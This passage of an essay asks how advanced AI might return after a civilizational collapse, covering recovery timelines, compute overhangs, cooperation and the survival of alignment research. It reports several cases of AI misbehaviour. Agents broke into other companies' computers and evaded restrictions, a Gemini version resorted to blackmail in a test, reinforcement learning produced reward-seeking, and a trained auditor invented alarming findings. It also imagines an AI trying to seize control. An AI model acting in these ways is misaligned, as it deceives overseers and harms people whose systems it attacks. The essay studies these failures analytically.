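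Christian's comparison is more convincing for farming and cities than for industry. Several regions developed complex farming societies independently, but Jehn points out that the Industrial Revolution arguably happened only once, in Great Britain, and spread from there. A single case cannot show whether industrialization was likely or a fluke.

Mokyr's argument has a different weakness when applied to a collapse. It concerns how people first industrialized without knowing that industry was possible, but survivors with science books would already have the scientific method and many of its results. His worry becomes serious if the dark age lasts so long that people stop reading those books or stop believing them.

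In the GiveWell essay, Beckstead thinks a full recovery is significantly more likely than not, but he takes permanent stagnation seriously. Science may depend on experienced researchers who pass on tacit knowledge to students, and on institutions that support them, and only a limited number of places have both. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could stall progress for decades or return it to its pre-industrial pace.

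### What past disasters can show

Cities can recover quickly from physical destruction. Davis and Weinstein followed 303 Japanese cities through the American bombing of the Second World War. The cities whose populations fell most between 1940 and 1947 generally grew fastest afterwards, and the typical city returned to its old relative size within about 15 years. When the analysis accounted for each city's growth before the war, the bombed cities had made up about three quarters of the lost growth by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government reconstruction money explained very little of this recovery.

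Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their prewar growth trends, although Hiroshima took a little longer than most cities. By the study's figures, which undercount the dead, the bombings immediately killed 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's.

This is good evidence that people can replace buildings and factories quickly when they still have their skills and can get supplies from elsewhere, but it is much weaker evidence about a global collapse. Davis and Weinstein measured how Japan's population was distributed among its cities, and a country could regain its old distribution without regaining its old technology. In the average city that had any deaths, the bombing killed only about 1% of the population, so most of the refugees could come home. Japan also still had farms, a government and, before long, foreign trade.

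Even with such advantages, recovery isn't guaranteed. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a later study of Germany, in which West German cities recovered much as the Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not. Allied bombers had hit cities in both halves of the country, so much of the difference presumably came from what happened after the war, when the two halves had very different governments and economies.

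The Black Death is closer to a global collapse in the share of people it killed. It killed an estimated 30% to 60% of Europe's population between 1346 and 1350, whereas neither world war nor the 1918 flu killed more than about 5% of the world's people. Western Europe came through it, and surviving peasants even gained from higher wages. But medieval villages grew their own food and could carry on without distant suppliers, which a modern city can't do. Beckstead adds that the plague came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it couldn't have interrupted that progress.

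The historical cases therefore support expecting a quick recovery from the ten-year setback, in which most people, skills and institutions survive. None of them comes close to a worldwide loss of industry that lasts for generations.

### How long might each stage take?

Advanced AI needs reliable electricity, then simple chips, then chips fast enough for AI, and finally large data centers. The table gives guesses for how many years each stage would add, assuming recovery succeeds at all. The stages would overlap somewhat.

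| Stage | Ten-year setback | Setback of a century | Industry lost for many generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable regional electricity | 1–5 | 10–30 | 200–400 |
| Simple chips | 1–3 | 15–40 | 30–80 |
| Chips fast enough for advanced AI | 2–5 | 20–50 | 30–80 |
| Large data centers | 1–3 | 5–15 | 5–20 |
| Total | 5–16 | 50–135 | 265–580 |

The estimates in the ten-year column are the most reliable, because the usual delivery times for electrical transformers and lithography machines are known, and engineers would be repairing factories they had worked in before.

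A mild collapse might delay AI by even less than the table suggests, since developers could reuse their old chips. Even if 9% of GPUs failed each year, almost 1.9 million of those Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone would still work after five years. Researchers could resume large training runs as soon as they had enough electricity, without waiting for new chips. The delay might then be only three or four years, if anyone was willing to use scarce power for training.

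The century column is based mainly on the original history of electronics. The upper figures for the two chip stages add up to 90 years, slightly more than the nearly 80 years between the first transistor and the chips of 2026. They assume that written descriptions would save rebuilders as little time as they saved the Soviet bomb designers. The lower figures add up to 35 years and assume that good records, and knowing which approaches work, would cut the time by more than half. Either assumption could be wrong. Making chips takes far more steps than making a bomb, so missing know-how might cause more trouble, but chipmakers had a large commercial market paying for each improvement along the way, which the bomb designers did not.

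The best available basis for estimating the longest setback is Jehn's figure of 500 years to go from a pre-industrial society to a modern one. He bases it on the share of workers in farming, which began to fall around 1500 in the countries that industrialized early. He counts about 300 years of slow preparation and 200 of rapid change. Countries that industrialized later could go much faster. China, which could buy machines and learn from countries that already had industry, cut its farming share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years. Jehn expects survivors of a global collapse to lack that help and so to need closer to the full 500 years.

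The range in the table begins well below 500 years because old books and salvaged machines might replace some of the help. A society that had lost interest in science could take far longer than the table's upper estimate of 580 years.

The delay would be much longer if people fell below a complex farming society. Jehn cites a study of 23 historical regions, which typically took about 2,500 years to go from early farming to pre-industrial complexity. He estimates that reaching modern technology from hunting and gathering would take around 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These figures assume favorable conditions such as a stable climate. He thinks a society of hunter-gatherers might well remain one, since humans lived without farming for most of their history.

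Jehn is also less optimistic than MacAskill about the last step. He guesses that people would probably return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years if the collapse hadn't ruined the environment, but he is quite unsure whether they would get any further. The two are partly considering different cases. MacAskill imagines a world that loses most of its people but keeps many of its skills and presumably some of its libraries, while Jehn's method treats each step as if people were taking it for the first time. If a collapse lasted many generations, recovery would depend on how much people remembered, and a chance of permanent loss well above MacAskill's 5% seems reasonable.

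### Why AI could return faster than it first arose

AI development might go quickly once people could make the chips again. In the original history of AI, chips, training methods and spending grew together over decades. In a rebuilt world, researchers might have the methods on paper long before anyone could make the chips. Unused knowledge or hardware like this is called an overhang, and progress can jump when the missing ingredient arrives.

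The size of the jump depends on how much the methods have improved. Suppose for simplicity that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of AI every year. Ten years of progress would then reduce the requirement about 1,000-fold. Suppose also that training an AI like those of 2026 takes 100,000 of today's GPUs, and that the first suitable chips from a rebuilt industry are a hundredth as fast. A society that still had the methods of 2026 would need 10 million of these chips, while one that had only the methods of 2016 would need about 10 billion.

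If the computation that a fixed budget could buy then doubled every two years, hardware alone would take 20 years to close that thousandfold gap. Preserved methods could therefore bring AI back up to 20 years sooner, though the saving would be somewhat smaller if researchers without them rediscovered a few of the ideas in the meantime. If better methods halved the computation needed only every two years, the gap would be 32-fold and the saving about 10 years.

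One objection to this calculation is that many improvements reach their full benefit only in very large training runs. A new design might beat an old one by a wide margin on 100,000 GPUs but barely beat it on a hundred. Suppose the methods of 2026 are worth a factor of 1,000 in the largest runs but only 30 in small ones. Rebuilders with few chips would then get only the factor of 30, and their early systems would be weaker than the simple calculation implies. The factor would grow as they built bigger data centers. This effect is a good reason to expect AI to return later, but it would also make the final part of the rise steeper.

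Investors would probably fund AI sooner as well. The first time, companies raised their spending in steps, as each larger model proved worth its cost. Investors who had read about the 2020s could pay for an enormous data center as soon as there were enough chips to fill it. One of MacAskill's readers pointed out that many of the richest people today saw early which technologies would matter, so a recovering society would have a huge incentive to study the one before it. If anyone had preserved a model's weights, developers could skip training and run the old model on the first server large enough to hold it.

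History contains few jumps of this kind. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event paused a technology while its most important input kept improving. The search found no good examples. The closest was the land speed record, which made no significant progress between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. The record rose rapidly for two years after a jet-powered car first broke it, but didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

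There is no sign that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper when Prohibition ended in the United States, since Americans drank less after the ban than before it. One might have expected a jump there too, because manufacturing in general improved a great deal between 1920 and 1933. A reader suggested American aircraft carriers, which the navy built in large numbers during the Second World War after two decades of arms treaties and tight budgets. The essay's author found the naval records too unreliable to use, and another reader objected that the war would have caused a building boom anyway.

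These examples are only loosely relevant to a collapse. AI Impacts was considering a government pause on AI while chips kept improving, and its explanations for the lack of overhangs fit that situation. For instance, governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and talented people move to other fields while it lasts. A collapse needn't involve a ban, and it would destroy the chips while leaving at least some of the methods.

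The Soviet bomb project is a closer parallel. Its designers had instructions for the bomb but had to build the industry to make it, and they were no faster than the Americans. This is a reason to be less confident that AI would return quickly. However, the Soviet designers struggled mainly with materials and engineering, and in AI most problems of that kind arise in making the chips. The main training methods are mathematics and software, which can be written down much more completely. A rebuilding society might therefore take a century or more to make fast chips, but then only a few years to get from its first useful neural networks to advanced AI, a step that has already taken present society well over a decade.

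## Would a rebuilding world cooperate over AI better or worse than today's?

If a war caused the collapse, the rebuilding world would probably cooperate less well over AI than today's does. If people blamed the collapse on AI itself, they might cooperate better. After a solar storm or a pandemic, cooperation could be better or worse. Nearly all the arguments rest on judgment and historical analogy.

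Cooperation matters because developers who fear losing a race have a reason to skip safety work. A developer that spends an extra year on testing could lose the lead unless its rivals do the same.

### How much cooperation is there to lose?

Most cooperation over AI in late 2026 is voluntary. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord has four voluntary steps, including internal safety controls, an outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon attended the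 meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*).

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed to those listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of these steps by itself requires a company to hold back a model. Still, six fierce competitors have agreed to let outsiders check their work, which is better than nothing.

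The United States and China are discussing AI while competing over it. In September they held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. That month President Xi Jinping visited Washington and urged safeguards, which Trump resisted, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs.

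In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this in a television interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead over China, and in the same week his government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Unlike those limits, which have legal force, the understanding on military AI is so far only a verbal promise.

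The European Union and California have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to follow safety rules. But these laws apply only to companies that do business there, and they don't restrain the American or Chinese government.

A rebuilt world would therefore need only modest cooperation to match today's formal agreements, but it might find it harder to match the conditions behind them. The two leading AI powers are now at peace, and their leaders meet several times a year. A small number of companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so relatively few people would have to agree on a limit.

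### Why a collapse might make cooperation worse

In the GiveWell essay, Beckstead thinks a misaligned superintelligence would be much more likely if its builders were "less capable and thoughtful scientists in a violence-prone world" under an authoritarian regime, rather than highly capable scientists in open societies. A catastrophe could bring this about by hitting the main centers of science and liberal government hardest, which would shift power toward authoritarian states. It could also reverse the long decline in wars between countries. Beckstead notes that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons program during the Cold War, and he fears what a similar program could do with better technology.

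He wrote this in 2015, before today's race between AI companies began. Since then, highly capable scientists in an open society have built agents that broke into other companies' computers, so talent and political freedom are not enough to prevent such failures. But the public learned about those break-ins and outside experts could study them, whereas an authoritarian government could have kept them secret.

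Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the far future, argues in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that catastrophes make war more likely by disrupting societies. He argues that war in turn speeds up technology, makes governments more willing to take risks to get it first, and leaves them too hostile to make agreements. He expects governments to build advanced AI, or at least control it, because they would see it as a threat to national security.

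Tomasik's main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States built the first bomb during the Second World War, in a project that employed more than 130,000 people, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed during the Cold War. India's program grew out of its conflict with China, Pakistan's out of its 1971 war with India, and Israel's out of its wars with its neighbors.

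These cases are good evidence that countries in conflict want powerful weapons. They don't show how often conflict leads to an arms race, because Tomasik began with countries that built a bomb and left out those that fought wars without trying to build one. Survivors without industry also couldn't race to build AI, even if they were enemies. So the wars that matter most are the ones people are fighting or expecting when fast chips become available again, which could be a century after the collapse.

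Hostility could make a careful government reckless, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that two powers can each develop AI carefully or rush. If both are careful, there is a 5% chance of ruin, and otherwise they share the benefits, which each values at 90 out of 100. If either rushes, the chance of ruin is 20%. If only one rushes and ruin is avoided, that power wins everything, which is worth 100. If both rush, each is equally likely to win. The loser lives under the winner, which is worth 60 if the winner is tolerable and 0 if it is brutal. The table gives the average value of each choice to one power, counting ruin as 0.

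| Own choice | Rival is careful | Tolerable rival rushes | Brutal rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 85.5 | 48 | 0 |
| Rush | 80 | 64 | 40 |

Both powers do best if both are careful, but caution is worthwhile for a power only if it is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. A power facing a tolerable rival should be careful if it thinks the rival has less than about a 26% chance of rushing. If the rival is brutal, the threshold drops to about 12%. A recent war would make each side seem more brutal to the other and more likely to rush, so it would push both toward recklessness even if neither wanted to conquer anyone.

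MacAskill thinks today's world is unusually democratic and liberal, and that a catastrophe, with or without war, would partly leave the character of society to chance again. If today's world is better than 80% of the worlds that history could have produced, an independent random draw from those worlds would be worse four times out of five. He applies the same argument to AI. He believes society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, so he expects a second attempt to be riskier. In one illustration, he puts the risk at 5% the first time and 20% the second.

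He adds that a worldwide catastrophe is a sign that the world was fairly free beforehand, because a single authoritarian world government might prevent many wars and other disasters that independent states would not. Societies that suffer a collapse would therefore tend to be freer than average, and would have more to lose if their political order were decided again.

This reasoning depends on comparing a rebuilding society to a fresh draw. Survivors of a ten-year setback would keep most of their laws, habits and political parties, and even a century later people could read about elections and human rights. Their society would resemble ours much more than a random draw would. MacAskill himself said that he did not find the case for worse values very strong, and that people who like the present order might be biased toward believing it. The estimate that society is handling AI unusually well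 is also hard to check, because we have no other civilization's AI transition to compare with ours.

### Why survivors might be more careful

A catastrophe could also act as a warning shot, leading survivors to guard against worse disasters. People who had lived through a global blackout would know from experience that civilization can fail, and they might take warnings about AI more seriously.

Beckstead doubts this because he thinks people mostly learn about the kind of disaster they suffered. Advocates of better pandemic defenses often cite the 1918 flu, for example, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. MacAskill doesn't think the 1918 flu even made the world better prepared for Covid-19, but one of his readers thinks the response, including the rapid development of vaccines, would probably have been worse without earlier pandemics.

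In a comment on Beckstead's essay, Soeren Mindermann argued that the 1918 flu was a poor test because it did not result from a failure of global coordination, whereas many of the worst future risks probably would. He suggested that a catastrophe caused by such a failure might teach countries to coordinate better in general. Beckstead replied that coordination failures had probably played a major part in many terrible wars, but that those wars did not seem to have made countries much better at dealing with climate change.

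The world wars give some support to both men's views. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, both to prevent another such war. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the United Nations as a possible example of cooperation improving after a catastrophe. But Tomasik thinks wars usually lead to more wars, and he doubts the Second World War would have happened without the First. Colin Rust, another of Beckstead's commenters, similarly noted that crises tend to cluster.

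Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison with AI, because people had seen what the technology could do. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, however, the two governments quickly set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop most nuclear tests. A warning can lead enemies to cooperate, but apparently this is more likely when both sides are frightened at the same time and the remedy is fairly simple.

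If lessons are as specific as Beckstead thinks, survivors' AI policy would depend more on their memories of AI than on their memories of the collapse. One of MacAskill's readers expects a later civilization to discover early on that its predecessor had built something like advanced AI, and thinks this would transform the politics of AI. If the records of 2026 survived, researchers would find it harder to dismiss the dangers of AI as science fiction than researchers did in the 1990s, because they would know of real agents that evaded restrictions and attacked other computers.

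Beliefs about the danger can matter more than hostility. In the earlier example, suppose survivors think rushing carries a 50% chance of ruin instead of 20%. A power facing a brutal rival should then be careful unless it thinks the rival is more than about 59% likely to rush. Under the original assumptions, that threshold was 12%.

But the same records would also describe AI systems that proved famous theorems and wrote much of the world's software. A poor country trying to catch up might care more about those achievements than about a few break-ins that caused limited harm. The records would be much more frightening if AI had caused the collapse.

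Some optimists hope that survivors could also fix institutions that no longer work well, which are hard to reform now because many people benefit from them as they are. One of MacAskill's readers suggests that a second try might not be so bad, partly because a collapse would remove some of those obstacles and people rebuilding could study why the old institutions had failed. However, a collapse would also remove institutions that do work, and people short of food and electricity may accept whichever leader can provide both.

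Tomasik mentions a 1954 experiment in which researchers turned two groups of boys at a summer camp into enemies, then reconciled them by giving them problems they could solve only together. Rebuilding a power grid across a border might have a similar effect on the countries involved. He calls this idea extremely speculative, and the experiment may not apply to countries after a collapse, since the boys had enough food and no armies.

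The last optimistic argument is that social progress might continue while industry lagged. Suppose a catastrophe set industry back a century but education, law and diplomacy by only thirty years. People would then reach advanced AI with about seventy more years of social progress than without the catastrophe.

Beckstead gave two reasons for doubting that the extra time would help much. People find it hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance because they don't know what work it will require, and much of that work becomes easier as the technology gets closer. He also thought the quality of the people and institutions in charge would matter more than an early start.

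Mindermann pointed out that those people and institutions could improve with extra time. At best, he wrote, humanity might gain a few hundred years with as much social progress as the last few hundred, though he called this fairly optimistic. He added that people who expect institutions to be unready when advanced AI arrives might see a major catastrophe as the only path to a good outcome.

Beckstead accepted that more time could help, but he saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress, since it might damage whatever drives both. His best guess was that civilization would be reasonably well prepared if it stayed on its existing path. If he is right, the potential harm from a major disruption is greater than the potential benefit.

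The two men therefore differ mainly over how well the existing path is going. Beckstead was right that preparation gets easier as a technology approaches, since by 2026 researchers could test real models for deception and other failures that people in 2015 could only imagine. It is less clear that institutions have kept up. The main agreement among American AI companies is voluntary and has no penalties, and they signed it only after the summer's break-ins. Someone who considers this agreement hopelessly inadequate has less reason to fear a redraw, although cooperation can certainly get worse.

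### Would democracy return?

Much of the pessimistic case assumes that a collapse would leave fewer or weaker democracies. A forum study written in September 2025 challenges this assumption. In its scenario, a country falling behind in AI panics and starts a war that turns nuclear. Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, and this nuclear winter quickly reduces the world's population to below a billion. The study then examines Beckstead and MacAskill's reasons for expecting worse government afterwards.

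One of those reasons is that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies. The study's author thinks this is probably wrong, and that democracies would survive disproportionately well. Some other research supports this view. *Participation, inclusion, democracy, and resilience*, a review of work on the past, reports that societies with less hierarchy and wider participation had more stable populations after catastrophes, while strict adherence to rules made no clear difference. *Democratic Resilience* adds that democracies have generally managed crises better than other countries in recent decades, although democracy is now somewhat in decline. These results come from much smaller disasters, such as large volcanic eruptions, and they don't show whether societies that survive well also cooperate well with their neighbors.

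Another reason is that democracy may have been a lucky accident. To test this, the author had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score each for how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. The author quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America, and in Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. All the other democracies were cultural descendants of these, especially of Greece.

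The author had previously known only of Athens and expected fewer than four. The author concludes that if a collapse left more than a few dozen independent societies, at least one would probably develop some democratic features. As a rough check, if each society had a 4-in-74 chance of inventing democracy, there would be about an 81% chance that at least one of 30 independent societies would invent it.

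The author rightly calls this weak evidence. An AI model chose and scored the civilizations, and different definitions of "civilization" or "democratic" could easily change the count. Athens, for example, excluded women and enslaved people from politics. The 74 cases also aren't independent, since many of these societies learned from one another. And one democracy among 30 societies would have little influence over AI unless it was one of the richest.

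The count is most relevant to a collapse so long that people forget democracy. After a shorter one, survivors could copy it from books or memory. The author thinks democracy might have appeared around the time of industrialization even without ancient examples. Overall, the author expects a post-collapse civilization to be democratic, though probably less so on average than today's, and to have values about as good. The author mainly concludes that Beckstead and MacAskill were too confident.

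Tomasik considers a related reason for hope, that advanced technology may require a fairly open society. He cites *Why Nations Fail*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that societies ruled by a small elite can grow while catching up with more advanced ones, but struggle to innovate afterwards. But a rebuilding society would spend most of its recovery catching up, guided by the old world's books. An authoritarian government might therefore recover much of the old world's technology before its lack of openness held it back. Tomasik also notes that China is technologically advanced without being a democracy, and concludes that technology seems more inevitable than democracy because military competition forces countries to develop technology.

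A return to democracy might not bring back cooperation over AI. In September 2026 China's authoritarian leader, Xi Jinping, urged safeguards, while the elected American president resisted them. Xi's government might not accept inspections or limits, but the episode shows that voters don't automatically choose the more cautious policy. Democracy probably helps more with openness, since journalists, courts and legislators can expose what a developer would prefer to hide, which makes it easier for other countries to believe a promise.

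### How the cause would affect trust

Survivors' attitudes would depend heavily on whom or what they blamed for the collapse. The table gives rough guesses, with late 2026 as the baseline.

| Cause | Likely target of blame | Likely effect on cooperation over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | Nature, or governments that failed to prepare | Little change |
| Natural pandemic | Nature, or the country where it began | Little change or slightly worse |
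| Cyberattack on power grids | A suspected state, perhaps the wrong one | Worse |
| Nuclear war | The enemy | Much worse |
| AI-caused disaster | AI, its developers or a rival country | Better if people blame the technology, worse if they blame a rival |

A solar storm creates no enemies, so it gives the best chance of keeping existing relationships. But survivors would learn little about AI from it, and would more likely spend their money on protecting electrical transformers than on auditing AI companies. Hunger could still create conflict later, as refugees crossed borders and governments fought over food.

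After a nuclear war, survivors would have strong reasons to distrust one another. In an online exchange about nuclear war and AI, one writer argued that the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, and so would rush to build powerful AI with less care. A reader replied that survivors might instead fear dangerous technology and try hard to avoid another disaster. The writer found this plausible if the catastrophe looked like an accident, but less so after a nuclear war. The writer thought it somewhat more plausible that survivors would form a world government to prevent another war. Both said they were very uncertain.

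An AI-caused disaster would be the most relevant warning. Suppose an AI system tried to seize control and people stopped it only by shutting down the world's power grids. Survivors everywhere would remember the same enemy, and a proposal to limit AI would need little explanation. But if one country's military AI had attacked another country's grid, the victims might blame that country instead of the technology, and might even conclude that they needed stronger AI of their own. The cause of a cyberattack can be hard to establish even with working computers, and after a collapse much of the evidence would be gone.

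### Who would be left to cooperate?

The number of groups that could build advanced AI also matters. Suppose each has a 90% chance of keeping to a safety agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it would be 81% with two groups, 53% with six, and 12% with 20. A recovery in which many small states regained industry together could therefore be more dangerous than today's world, even if each state were as trustworthy as today's powers.

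If only one region kept its industry, it would have no foreign rival and could develop AI slowly, though it might still contain several competing companies, as the United States does now. MacAskill thinks a world led by one broadly trusted coalition would be less likely to suffer another great war, but he warns that a malevolent or incompetent coalition could put the world on a terrible course. One of his readers doubts that such a world would be stable, because elites may treat their people worse when they have no outside enemy to fear.

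The rest of the world would depend on the surviving region's decisions. Denkenberger and colleagues are unsure whether countries that escaped a regional disaster would help the victims, leave them alone or conquer them. Help could create goodwill that lasted until advanced AI returned, while conquest would create resentment. The surviving region could also trade food and equipment for promises not to build AI, which would give it more influence over other countries than any government has today.

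Nuclear winter would probably damage the Northern Hemisphere most. MacAskill names New Zealand and parts of South America among the places likely to suffer less. Several countries in these regions are stable democracies that have little part in the rivalry between the United States and China, so a recovery led by them might begin with less hostility. But they would have to build most of an AI industry from scratch. By the time they had done so, the northern powers might have recovered or new rivals appeared.

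### Would bad values fade before AI returned?

The forum study raises two remaining worries about values. A collapse might make the world more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, a dictatorship over everyone that might never end. It might also make values worse only temporarily, but if people built advanced AI during that period, the AI could make those values permanent, which is usually called lock-in.

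A society's values normally change because rulers die, young people disagree with their parents, and dissatisfied people emigrate, protest or rebel. A government could train advanced AI systems to enforce its current beliefs and watch for dissent. Such systems wouldn't grow old or become disloyal. If they worked as intended, one generation could impose its beliefs on all later ones.

Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that bad values would fade before advanced AI returned. Whether they would depends largely on the length of the setback. Suppose, purely for illustration, that hostility left by a war halves every 25 years. After a ten-year setback, advanced AI might return in about 5 to 16 years, when 64% to 87% of the hostility would remain. After a century-long setback, it might take 50 to 135 years, and only 2% to 25% would remain. After many generations without industry, almost none would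 remain.

Some hostility fades quickly. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but in 1951 they agreed to pool their coal and steel industries. North and South Korea, however, are still enemies, though the Korean War stopped in 1953. Governments, schools and armies can keep hostility alive long after most of the people who fought have died, so it is too simple to assume that hostility fades at a steady rate.

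Useful lessons would also fade. After a ten-year setback, leaders would still remember the AI systems of 2026 and their failures. After a century, people would know them only from records, and after many generations perhaps only as legends. Cooperation may therefore be most likely after a setback of about a century, when most wartime hatred would have faded but written warnings could still survive. This is a guess, because nobody knows how fast the hatred or the lessons would fade.

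Longer delays also give new bad values time to develop. A dark age might produce rulers or religions much more intolerant than those of 2026, for reasons unrelated to the original catastrophe. Lock-in depends on who holds power in the few years when people first build advanced AI, and a delay of several centuries makes that almost impossible to predict.

Global totalitarianism is less likely while the whole world lacks industry, because a government that relies on horses and handwritten letters can't control every continent. The danger would grow during recovery, especially if one authoritarian power regained electricity, aircraft and computers decades before anyone else. A regional collapse that left an authoritarian power intact could produce the same imbalance immediately. It would kill fewer people than a global collapse, but it could leave a dictatorship that had no equally powerful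 rival and was already close to advanced AI.

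## Would knowledge of how to make AI safe survive?

Nearly all knowledge of how to make AI safe would survive a ten-year setback, because most of the people who have it would still be alive. After a century, the general ideas could survive on paper, but the practical skill would probably be gone. As things stand in 2026, survivors would probably keep more knowledge of how to build advanced AI than of how to align it, and this imbalance matters even more than how much safety knowledge survives.

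### What alignment researchers know

Alignment knowledge includes published papers on training methods, shared code, and test environments that give a model a chance to lie or cheat. Researchers also need trained models to experiment on. Some of the knowledge is their own experience, such as a sense of which strange results are worth worrying about.

Very little knowledge of how to make AI safe follows from first principles. Researchers mostly find a failure in a particular model, try to fix it and measure whether the fix worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents did this for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.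 The agents produced 1,601 methods. For every failure, the top method also helped on a test that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

It is less clear how far such methods would carry over to very different models. Chen and colleagues note that the tests need adjusting for each model, and they didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also had an agent search for a new solution for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model made by Anthropic. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The search method evidently carried over to the stronger model, but the agent still had to find a new solution for it.

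Some findings concern the quirks of a single model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a partly trained version of Google's Gemini had and other models lacked. It was confused about the date, for example, and in one contrived test it resorted to blackmail. Deleting the training examples that display such a trait often works surprisingly poorly. For certain small sets of prompts, the date confusion and blackmail persisted after the examples were deleted, but went away when a different AI wrote the answers. Engels and Nanda still don't know exactly which features of the data pass such traits on.

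Even a finding about AI training in general may not hold for the next model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misaligned behavior, and OpenAI found that this can teach a model to aim for its grader's approval instead of doing the intended task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so the difference could come from the setup. But if results can differ this much between two language models of the same period, people a century later should be careful about relying on such findings.

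The mathematical results are probably the most durable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for working out which reinforcement learning pressures make a trait more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a similar formal description and found that it contained the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. In AI training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

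For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers sound overconfident, and these earn a reward 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the overconfident share rises to 11.8% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after 20, although nobody meant to encourage overconfidence. This explanation fits on a page and would apply to almost any system that people trained by reward, whatever chips or software they used.

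### How much could disappear?

MacAskill thinks a severe collapse would destroy most alignment knowledge unless people made a deliberate effort to save it. Most of it exists only as digital files, which would decay in a long collapse, and very few people have the experience needed to use it.

If there were, for illustration, 1,000 experienced alignment researchers, a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would leave about one. That person would probably be too busy finding food to train a successor, and would have no large models to teach with.

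Some of what these researchers know is which approaches failed. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI to question other models and report hidden bad behavior. Under their first two scoring methods, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but they also had to include models with no planted bad behavior to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. Rosu and Wang published all this, so a later reader could avoid the same mistakes. Researchers never write up many other failures, and what they learned from those would be lost when they died.

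There is some evidence that experience matters less than MacAskill suggests. When Chen and colleagues took away the survey of earlier research, the agents working on sycophancy achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. But giving agents an experienced researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference. The first result comes from single runs, so it is only suggestive. Still, a good written survey seems able to convey much of what a newcomer needs, at least for failures that are easy to measure.

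However, the newcomers in that experiment were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already learned a great deal about AI from its training. People with the same survey and no such model would start out knowing much less. They might get help for a decade or two from an AI that still ran on salvaged hardware, but after that they would have only the books.

Experience probably matters most where no good test exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check. A research program could produce a convincing case that a system is safe without anyone noticing a serious error in it. The paper is about handing this research to AI agents, but people working from a century-old textbook could make the same mistake if they followed the steps correctly but didn't recognize that their system was different enough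 for the method to fail.

### Could survivors find it again, or rediscover it?

Several people who commented on a draft of MacAskill's argument were more optimistic. One thinks the most important algorithmic insights in AI could fit in a small book, provided readers were willing to do a lot of tedious work to apply them.

This is plausible for an idea like the Price equation, but much less so for Gemini's odd behavior. But the comment was about AI in general. A small book of AI's most important algorithms would mainly teach people how to build a capable system and might barely mention how to align one.

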